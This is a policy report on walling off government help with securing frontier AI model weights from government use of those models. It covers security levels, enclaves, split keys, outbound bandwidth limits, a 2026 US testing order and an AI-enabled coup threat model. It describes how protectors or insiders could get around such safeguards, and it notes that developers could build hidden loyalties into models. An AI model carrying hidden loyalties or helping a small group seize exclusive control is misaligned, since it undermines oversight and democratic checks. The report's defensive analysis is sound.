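# Separating government help with AI security from government use of the AI systems it protects

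## What the separation is and which two dangers it answers

A firewall between AI security assistance and government use is a legal, institutional or technical barrier that would let a state help AI companies protect their most capable models without gaining the power to run those models for its own purposes. It addresses two dangers: a foreign state may steal a powerful model from a company that cannot defend it alone, and the officials who help defend the model may gain control over it that nobody else has. Nearly all proposals for such a barrier come from the United States, as do most of the older arrangements that resemble one.

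### What a thief would gain

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means giving it inputs and getting back outputs or actions. Training costs far more than inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs computing hardware and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

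A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and the company cannot retrieve it. But the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so defenders can notice or block a large transfer.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. RAND did count "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of weights being leaked, as distinct from stolen, among the top models of their day, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

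The widely publicized accusations of 2026 concern distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The White House accused China of it in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA (the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks) issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The firms allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China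 of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Better protection of the models' weights would not stop distillation, because it uses ordinary access to the models and does not involve taking the weights.

The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders cannot check this.

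### RAND's five security levels

The argument that companies need the government's help goes back to the same RAND study. Its team interviewed some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in. The team sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class.

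| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program |
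| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing) |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers of defense |

RAND judged that reaching the top level was "currently not possible" and that realizing all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community." The word "likely" matters because the experts agreed about the low levels but disagreed about the high ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, and if they are right, even government help would not be enough.

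The levels are now more than two years old, and companies have changed their safeguards since. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had activated a stricter tier of its own safeguards in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost. In the same policy update, it quoted RAND's assessment of SL5 and warned that the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

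The most detailed attempt at the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that started in March 2025 and draws on security engineers from AI labs, data center operators and government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They consider an attacker with up to $1 billion, years to work, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

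Their draft shows how far a private route might go. The company's own security chief would certify the secure facilities, and a five-tier system of private vetting would replace government clearances. Vetting looks like the weakest part of the private route. The drafters call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of clearances and leave open whether it is good enough. If it is not, labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

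Others have reached similar conclusions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the security levels from model weights to the techniques that improve models, and found that some measures at the top two levels might not be achievable without the government. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority, followed by better sharing of threat information. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

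These works should not count as independent confirmations. Sella Nevo led the RAND study, wrote the sprint proposal and co-wrote the two other papers; the task force took its levels from RAND, and Anthropic quoted RAND. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a security company that, as they disclose, could profit if people follow its advice. Still, the task force drew on security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and on a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who had good reason to find a purely private solution if one existed, and they left the vetting question unanswered.

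### The danger from the protectors

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but it briefly notes that companies will find their model weights significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. An agency that already helps run a company's defenses would start from a better position than any outside attacker.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains why that would matter so much. It begins with an old check on power, which is that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking would weaken this check, because whoever directs them needs fewer willing people. The paper describes three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders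 could staff the state with AI systems loyal only to themselves, developers could build hidden loyalties into their models, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems.

The exclusive-access argument bears most directly on security assistance. Only a handful of organizations build frontier models, and rising costs or government centralization could shrink that number. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Executives or officials could then demand sole access to its newest systems, citing productivity or security. With that access, they could develop autonomous weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or hack into AI systems that the military already uses. A slower route would be to use the models to plan propaganda and search for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Control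 of a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Security assistance leads there only if the protecting agency can run the model and others lack anything comparable. An agency with a copy of a chatbot that millions of people use has gained little, unless its copy lacks the usual restrictions. But strong security makes the second condition more likely. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 chiefly for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, at a stage when a model's value comes more from internal work than from customers. Such a model would sit on an isolated network, where few people could reach it and outsiders might know little about what it can do.

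The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and it rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups, since nobody has yet staged a coup with AI. It also applies to companies as well as governments. A chief executive could exploit exclusive access as well as a general could, and a firewall aimed at government agencies would not constrain the executive. Forethought's remedies therefore include information security strong enough to hold against a company's own senior executives, along with rules for AI behavior and terms in government contracts. This means that leaving the weights poorly protected would be a bad way to prevent misuse by those who protect them.

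### Four degrees of government involvement

"Government involvement" can mean advice, operating defenses, custody or use, and distinguishing these four degrees makes much of the disagreement about it easier to follow.

An agency gives advice when it passes on intelligence about attackers, writes standards or reviews a company's plans, without touching the company's systems. It operates defenses when its own staff monitor networks, vet employees or guard buildings. It has custody when it holds the weights, or the keys that unlock them, whether or not it may run the model. It uses the model when it runs, modifies or directs the model for its own purposes. Directing includes ordering the company to run the model on the agency's behalf, so an agency can use the model without any official logging in.

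A firewall lets the government do some mix of advising, operating defenses and holding custody, but forbids it from using the AI systems it protects. The firewall's designers have to decide whether the ban covers an agency that buys access on the same terms as any other customer, or only use that arises from the protective role.

The risk rises steeply along this scale. An agency that only advises has no model to run, while an agency with custody of a complete set of weights lacks only the hardware, which a large state has. Only a legal prohibition, or a technical device such as a key split among several holders, then keeps it from using the model. Much of the help that security researchers have requested is at the safer end. Classified threat intelligence is advice. Vetting is a form of operating defenses, and it concerns people more than weights. Deterrence, the top priority in the survey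 by Gekker and colleagues, requires no access to a company.

### One project or several

Where the separation would have to be depends on whether there is a single national AI project or several private ones. With several companies, it lies between each company and the agencies that help it. With one government project, the people who protect the AI systems and the people who use them belong to the same organization, so any separation has to be within the government.

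Hadshar and Davidson tentatively argued against merging Western AGI projects into one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) They grant that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security. But it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and a big enough project would have as many people and buildings to protect as the separate ones. They suggest that the government could instead provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them. The government would have a motive to do this because it wants to keep the weights from China, and companies would have a motive to improve their security if they had to meet a high standard to stay in business.

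One commenter disagreed, replying that several projects are only as secure as the weakest and that every additional project adds people who might talk or spy. The objection is strong where the projects have models of similar capability, because a thief can then target the least secure one. A common standard would narrow the gap between the weakest project and the rest, but it would not reduce the number of people involved. The objection does not answer the other half of the case, which is about power. Competing projects check one another because each has to survive, whereas the checks inside a single project would be a matter of policy, which those in charge could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plans for such checks that seemed "nearly robust enough," and they asked what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had become very powerful. They judge centralization "probably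 net bad" overall, but warn that the relative size of the risks is unclear. Someone who fears theft much more than a coup could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project.

Some writers start from a centralized project and try to make it safe. In 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed that the United States build a national project with checks from the start, arguing that adding them later would be too late. That same year, Hastings-Woodhouse listed safety features for a centralized project. Both rely mainly on internal rules, the kind of protection that Hadshar and Davidson trust least.

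No one appears to have published a complete firewall design for either arrangement. RAND and the SL5 Task Force specify how to keep thieves out, while Forethought's recommendations address what insiders might do with their access. A full design would have to cover both. It would have to name the agency that helps, state what its staff may access for each defensive task, forbid use of the AI systems in terms that a court or an auditor could apply, and give someone outside the agency a way to detect violations. It would also have to settle, before any emergency, who may suspend the rules and for how long.

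## How much access each defensive task needs, and whether it allows running the model

Most of the help developers want from government agencies requires no access to a model's weights. The exceptions are intrusion response, key management and hosting. For these, encryption and special hardware can let an agency work on or around the machines without being able to copy the weights. But these techniques are designed to stop theft, and they do much less to stop people with authorized access from using a model for the wrong purpose.

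### Eight tasks in order of access

The table starts with the task that needs the least access. The "helper" is the agency or a contractor working for it.

| Task | Access the helper needs | Could the helper run or copy the model? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | None, since the agency sends information to the company | No | Limits on what the company reports back |
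| Staff vetting | Employees' personal records | No, but the helper gains influence over people who can | A vetting body separate from any agency that wants to use the model |
| Guarding buildings | Grounds and entrances | Not without entering the machine rooms | Guards posted outside, with escorts and two-person entry inside |
| Checking hardware supply chains | Chips and servers before installation | Not directly, but the helper could alter hardware to allow it later | Company staff present at inspections, and a second inspection by someone else |
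| Watching network traffic | Traffic records, sometimes content | No, but the helper could collect the model's outputs | Encrypted content, and one-way links that carry no commands |
| Responding to an intrusion | Administrator rights on company machines | Yes, wherever unencrypted weights are within reach | Confidential computing, a disconnected key service, brief and recorded access |
| Managing keys | The keys, or the rules for releasing them | Yes, with the encrypted weights and suitable hardware | Split keys, released only to approved software |
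| Hosting the weights | Buildings, power, networks and machines | Yes, if the helper also controls the keys or the software | Key holders and software reviewers outside the agency |

### Warnings, vetting, guards and hardware checks

An agency can warn a company about attackers without touching its systems. In a sprint proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Nevo asks intelligence agencies for regular and emergency reports on plots to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. When companies report incidents to the government, their reports could reveal how a model works. Gekker and colleagues therefore want to define the scope of the exchange and restrict how the information is used, without requiring companies to disclose proprietary details of their models.

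Vetting gives an agency information about people. In a clearance investigation, officials examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may require a polygraph. This is meant to show who could be bribed or blackmailed, but an agency could also use the files to get a favor from the people who control a model. It could also keep critics out of sensitive jobs by refusing to clear them. Gekker and colleagues describe a lighter option, in which officials run selected checks, such as one for ties to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a formal clearance. The agency would then learn less about each employee, and the company could keep the final decision.

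Guards can do most of their work outside the rooms that contain the machines. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows only people in the highest vetting tier to enter protected areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs an escort, who logs what they do. Guards responding to an alarm might have to go in before an escort arrives, because the government standards behind the draft call for a response within five minutes where sensitive material lies in the open and within fifteen where it is locked away. Guards who control the doors can also keep the company's own staff out, so they could help an agency seize a site even if they couldn't run anything inside it.

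Inspectors can check hardware without access to the weights, because chips and servers contain none when they arrive. They X-ray components, analyze their materials and run electrical tests. But anyone who handles a component before installation could also alter it, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass all other security mechanisms. Equipment supplied by an agency raises the same concern. The NSA certifies network encryptors to a higher standard than the commercial one, but only government bodies and their contractors can get these devices. The draft already requires two encryptors from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites, a rule it takes from the NSA. A developer could pair an NSA-certified device with an unrelated commercial one, so that a backdoor in either would not by itself expose the traffic.

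### Traffic monitoring and intrusion response

An agency that watches a network for intruders can learn a lot from records of which machines connect and how much data they exchange. The content of the traffic is more sensitive, because a rival could use the model's outputs for distillation. If the company encrypts each session from the user to the protected hardware, the agency sees only addresses and data volumes.

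Monitoring is harder at SL5 because a live feed to an agency would break the network's isolation. One possible compromise is a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. It could send traffic records out without letting commands back in, but it would need a strict speed limit to stop anyone from using it to send out the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes such diodes central to its design for protected facilities.

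Incident responders need far more access. To find and expel an intruder, they may use administrator rights to copy disks, read memory, install software and shut down accounts. An ordinary server running a model has the unencrypted weights in memory, and responders could copy them. They might also find weights elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, mentions copies on researchers' own laptops.

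Confidential computing prevents even an administrator from reading protected memory, but this also makes an incident harder to investigate. Gekker and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how to handle an incident without looking inside the protected area may be one barrier to adoption. Agency staff could examine everything outside that area while company engineers, working in pairs, handle the rest. The company could also disconnect the service that releases its keys, so that no machine could unlock a fresh copy of the weights during the response.

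Red-teaming, in which friendly hackers test the defenses, raises a similar problem even when there is no intruder. The sprint proposal published by IFP calls for quarterly exercises led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate a top state attacker, so this help would be hard to replace. But an agency that succeeds has practiced taking the weights and knows the way in before the company does. Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws, followed by a retest. A firewall would also need a rule, such as requiring testers to target a decoy file of the same size and never the real weights.

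### How encrypted weights reach approved hardware

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing closes this gap with an enclave, an isolated part of the hardware whose memory other software on the machine cannot read. Even the operating system has no access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how encrypted weights get into an enclave (Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, the security company mentioned earlier):

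1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. It also encrypts the key to that file with a master key, which stays in a separate key service.
2. The machine starts the enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
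4. The hardware signs an attestation, a report that contains the software's fingerprint and the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
6. If both are in order, the service decrypts the key to the weights, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it over.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

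An agency that runs the building or the servers would see only encrypted files and messages. If it started an enclave with its own software, the fingerprint would not match, so the key service would not release the key.

Software inside the enclave could itself leak the weights, so confidential computing also needs attestation, which lets the developer confirm that only software it has reviewed receives the key. Two-person approval guards against a single dishonest or coerced insider. Thiergart and colleagues call for it in sensitive operations on weights and keys, with at least one approver from the highest vetting tier. They also call for tamper-evident logs, which typically tie each entry cryptographically to the ones before it so that nobody can delete or rewrite an entry without leaving a trace. The logs would not prevent misuse by themselves, but an inspector could use them to establish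 when someone unlocked the weights and with which software.

Under these safeguards, the approved software answers any authorized user, whatever the request is for, so an agency with a valid account could use the model without breaking any encryption. The developer could prevent this by writing a restriction into the software, such as accepting only requests signed by named users and logging each one. The fingerprint would then cover the restriction, so nobody could remove it and still receive the key. This works for a rule about who may use the model, but a rule about purposes is much harder to enforce, because a request to find flaws in software can look the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

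### Outbound limits and the size of the weights

An outbound limit caps how fast data can leave the protected machines. It relies on the large size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, as they could with an idea for a better algorithm.

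Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

The largest models would take longer to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so Kimi K3 is useful here only as an example of scale. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would take about 37 minutes to copy at the higher speed and 259 days at the lower one.

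Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outbound data, so that it holds even if an attacker defeats the other defenses or nobody notices the theft. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs to send. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them. The draft also allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, which the limit does not cover, so these transfers need separate, strict approval rules.

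The bandwidth limit does far less to prevent misuse than theft, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabit per second is enough for some 31,000 tokens per second, or hundreds of conversations at once. An agency could therefore use the model in place with little inconvenience, even under a limit that would delay a thief by three months.

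### Splitting the key among three holders

A threshold key prevents any single organization from unlocking the weights alone. The developer splits the key into shares for several holders and decides how many must cooperate to rebuild it. In a standard method for a 2-of-3 key, the developer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the key's value. A 3-of-3 key uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

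Suppose, for illustration, that the developer, an agency and an independent custodian each hold one share. The agency wants to unlock the weights for an improper purpose, and each of the other two independently yields to its pressure with probability 0.2. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the agency needs only one of them to yield. Both resist with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agency succeeds with probability 0.36. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it needs both to yield, and its probability of success falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

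That ninefold difference depends on the holders deciding independently. If a single emergency order would lead either both holders or neither to yield, the agency succeeds with probability 0.2 under both rules. A custodian that relies on the agency for contracts or clearances may therefore add little protection.

Stricter rules also make the key less reliable. If each holder is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 3-of-3 key works 0.95³ = 85.7 percent of the time. A 2-of-3 key also works when exactly one holder is missing, so it works 99.3 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows a variant in which a second custodian replaces the agency.

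| | 2-of-3, agency holds a share | 3-of-3, agency holds a share | 2-of-3, agency holds no share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency succeeds, holders independent | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.104 |
| Agency succeeds, holders yield together or not at all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Key works when needed | 99.3% | 85.7% | 99.3% |

Giving the agency no share of the key looks like the best compromise here. To use the key, the agency would have to persuade two of the three holders, and the key would stay as reliable as before. The agency also couldn't stop the developer from unlocking its own model, as it could under a 3-of-3 rule by withholding its share.

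Key splitting has two inherent limits. The machine that combines the shares ends up with the whole key, so it should be an attested enclave. And once the weights are unlocked, the holders of the shares cannot control their use unless the system regularly locks them again and requires the holders' approval to unlock them.

### What the hardware can do in 2026

Confidential-computing hardware has had serious flaws, so a developer cannot rely on it as the only barrier. The design of current AI chips also falls short of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas under the draft the AI chip would control both itself. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand, and a government agency that hosted the machines would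 have the physical access needed for such attacks.

Companies are adopting confidential computing anyway. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring it to commercial AI services, as are Amazon and Anthropic. Hardware from different makers still lacks a common attestation standard, which makes it harder for an outsider to check what is running.

A more radical idea is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all calculations involving them internally. It would have no operating system and no command for reading the weights out. Its designers would store the weights in write-once memory, keep them separate from the inputs and outputs, and might have the device erase its secrets if opened. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the security should slow the model by less than 10 percent. They cite industry estimates of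 18 months to four years to make the device resistant to tampering by a leading state, and expect the complete module to take several years.

Such a module would come closer than anything available today to letting an agency host a model it cannot copy. But anyone allowed to prompt the model could still use its responses to distill it. It is also unclear who would control the module's keys. Gekker and colleagues note that with today's enclaves, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default.

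RAND's less ambitious proposal, which could be ready sooner, is for data centers that only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted entry. It says operators could build them to SL5 today with proven technology. Gekker and colleagues, several of them from RAND, expect AI labs to need at least five years to reach SL5. The estimates probably differ because a lab also has to protect training and research, which require more people and constantly changing software.

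### Hosting the weights in a government facility

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal AI testing center CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting weights, with help from federally funded research centers such as RAND. They would then build a prototype SL4 or SL5 facility where companies could move highly sensitive weights if necessary. IFP cites RAND's cost estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could contribute the hardware. The earlier sprint proposal goes further, to full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

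Both proposals combine protection with government use. IFP's prototype would serve sensitive government applications as well as hold company weights in an emergency. The pilot sites in the sprint proposal would run work for government clients and also take in models whose importance became clear only after training. A company that moved its weights there for safety would put them in a building where agencies already have the hardware and staff to run models.

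Model weights can't be run without computing power. A model of 2.8 terabytes needs at least that much fast memory, which would take fourteen chips if each had, for illustration, 200 gigabytes. Those chips could run one copy for a limited number of users. The scenarios in which AI replaces a government's staff or takes over AI research would need very many copies running at once, which would require large computing clusters and a great deal of electricity. Such clusters are scarce, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 percent of frontier computing power. Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its regulatory scheme on the huge, visible infrastructure that frontier development needs.

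Running a model takes both its weights and enough computing power, so a firewall can keep the two apart. An agency could, for example, guard an encrypted backup of the weights in a vault with no chips capable of running the model. That would hinder a small group of officials acting in secret more than a whole government, which could buy, rent or requisition a cluster. It would hinder neither if the agency's facility had its own cluster.

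Outsiders might also find it difficult to see what such a facility was running. Some tools that let outsiders check a data center's activity could also give attackers or insiders a way in, so IFP wants to build a separate data center for developing verification technology. IFP still asks for as much verification in the secure facility as security permits. Where verification and security conflict, better protection against theft would make misuse harder to detect.

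### Who could undo the separation

Someone has to maintain all these barriers, and that person can often remove them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the rules for releasing a key can decrypt the weights, however strict the current rules are. A cloud provider that hosts the key service is in a similar position. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that the keys for models that need SL4 or SL5 have to stay inside the enclave.

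Controlling the software gives a party just as much power. If one party alone builds the program that runs in the enclave, the others cannot be sure that it matches the source code they reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source code and compares the results, or, if that isn't possible, an analysis of the finished program. An agency or custodian could take part in such a review without receiving the weights, much as Oracle was to inspect TikTok's source code. However, the review has to cover every update, and urgent security patches leave little time for it.

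The chip manufacturer is harder to constrain. Under the SL5 draft, AI chips accept only firmware (the software built into the chip) that the manufacturer has signed. This keeps the developer and the agency from tampering with the firmware, but a government might compel the manufacturer to sign a version that switches off the protections. A change in firmware would normally appear in the attestation, and the key holders could then refuse to release the key until they had examined the new firmware. That would not help if the manufacturer also enabled the chip to sign false attestations.

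Emergency access is the easiest exception to justify. Under the federal standard for two-person approval, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, organizations should consider the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. But if the rule can be overridden, whoever may declare an emergency can do what the other safeguards forbid. Designers of technical locks on nuclear weapons also faced this problem. One safer arrangement would let any single key holder shut the model down but require the usual number of key holders to start it. Emergency permissions could also expire automatically and trigger an alert to an inspector outside the agency.

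A government can also control a model without any technical access. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. That order restricted use, but an order to run a model for an agency would bypass the technical barriers in the same way, because the company already has a working system and permission to use it. An independent key holder's refusal to unlock the weights would make no difference if the model was already running.

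## Access for pre-release testing under the 2026 US executive order

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks developers to let the US government test new models before release. Federal agencies can therefore already get a company's most capable model for a limited purpose. They receive it to measure how dangerous it is, not to guard it, so this isn't security assistance. But the order raises the same problem as a firewall, which is how to give officials a model for one job without letting them use it for others.

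### The process step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process. They first had to build a classified benchmark to measure how well models perform hacking and other cyber tasks, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," so a company may never learn how its model scored.

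The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon, none of whom has a veto. Read literally, the order's wording lets the director choose only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and most press accounts take it to cover the decision on each model as well. Developers cannot refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He wrote that a company can decline to hand over its model but can neither see nor contest the benchmark that put the model on the list.

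A developer may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," a phrase that makes the government the first of those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. His AI adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let labs take part without delaying their releases. The order does not require agencies to delete anything when the period ends.

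The order makes this access subject to safeguards on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and to "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements." The word "use" is the closest thing to a firewall in the order, but its meaning is unclear. It could limit what agencies do with the model, or only what they do with the developer's intellectual property. Either way, the order lets the officials who write the framework decide what the requirement contains.

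The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. This makes the government's access less exclusive, because outsiders can see what the model can do before its general release. But the government helps choose those outsiders, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

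The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it leaves powers under other laws unchanged. The export-license order that Anthropic received the same month was not issued under Section 3.

A developer also could not enforce the protections in court by relying on the order alone. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its officials. If an agency used a submitted model for espionage, the developer would need another basis for a lawsuit, such as a signed agreement.

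### What is known of the August framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the government does not broadcast everything unclassified. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

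Outsiders know about the framework only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters after the White House went through it with companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* on the meeting reports that these people described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and said the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and officials from several offices would take part in the review.

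A firewall would need both logs and multiple reviewers. Involving several offices would make it harder for any one of them to misuse a model without the others noticing, although it would also give more people access. Axios did not report who outside those offices would read the logs. It is also unclear whether the high-security environments belong to the developer, in which case agencies get supervised access to a model they do not hold, or to the government, in which case it has custody of the weights.

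Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the company's own staff, but it could also mean government employees, which would fit with the access logs. If it means government employees, the rule is a modest firewall. If it means company staff, the rule instead addresses the concern that companies use powerful models internally before anyone else has checked them. It could also give officials freer access than the developer for up to a month, a brief version of the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

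### Whether agencies may use the models they test

Neither the order nor the published policies around it forbid an agency from using a submitted model for its own operations. The framework may contain such a ban, since the order calls for "use" requirements, but neither Axios nor Fortune reported one.

In the same week, on June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay." It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing to close the gap between the models the public can get and the ones the agencies have. The memorandum also directs the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies secure their AI. This help may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises, assisting with vetting and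 strengthening data center security. The memorandum therefore orders some of the same agencies both to help secure companies' AI and to use advanced models, without requiring them to keep the two activities separate.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on or prevent its use. A developer that kept the keys to its model to stop misuse would have that power, so the clause would weaken this safeguard. The clause covers only systems that agencies have adopted, but a model could go from testing to adoption within weeks.

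The memorandum does forbid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The rules apply equally to every model, so even if agencies follow them strictly, they provide no extra protection for a model that an agency obtained for testing.

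A ban on use would probably not matter much for an ordinary commercial release if the agency can buy the same model a month later. It would matter more for a model the developer decides not to release, and for test copies without the usual safeguards.

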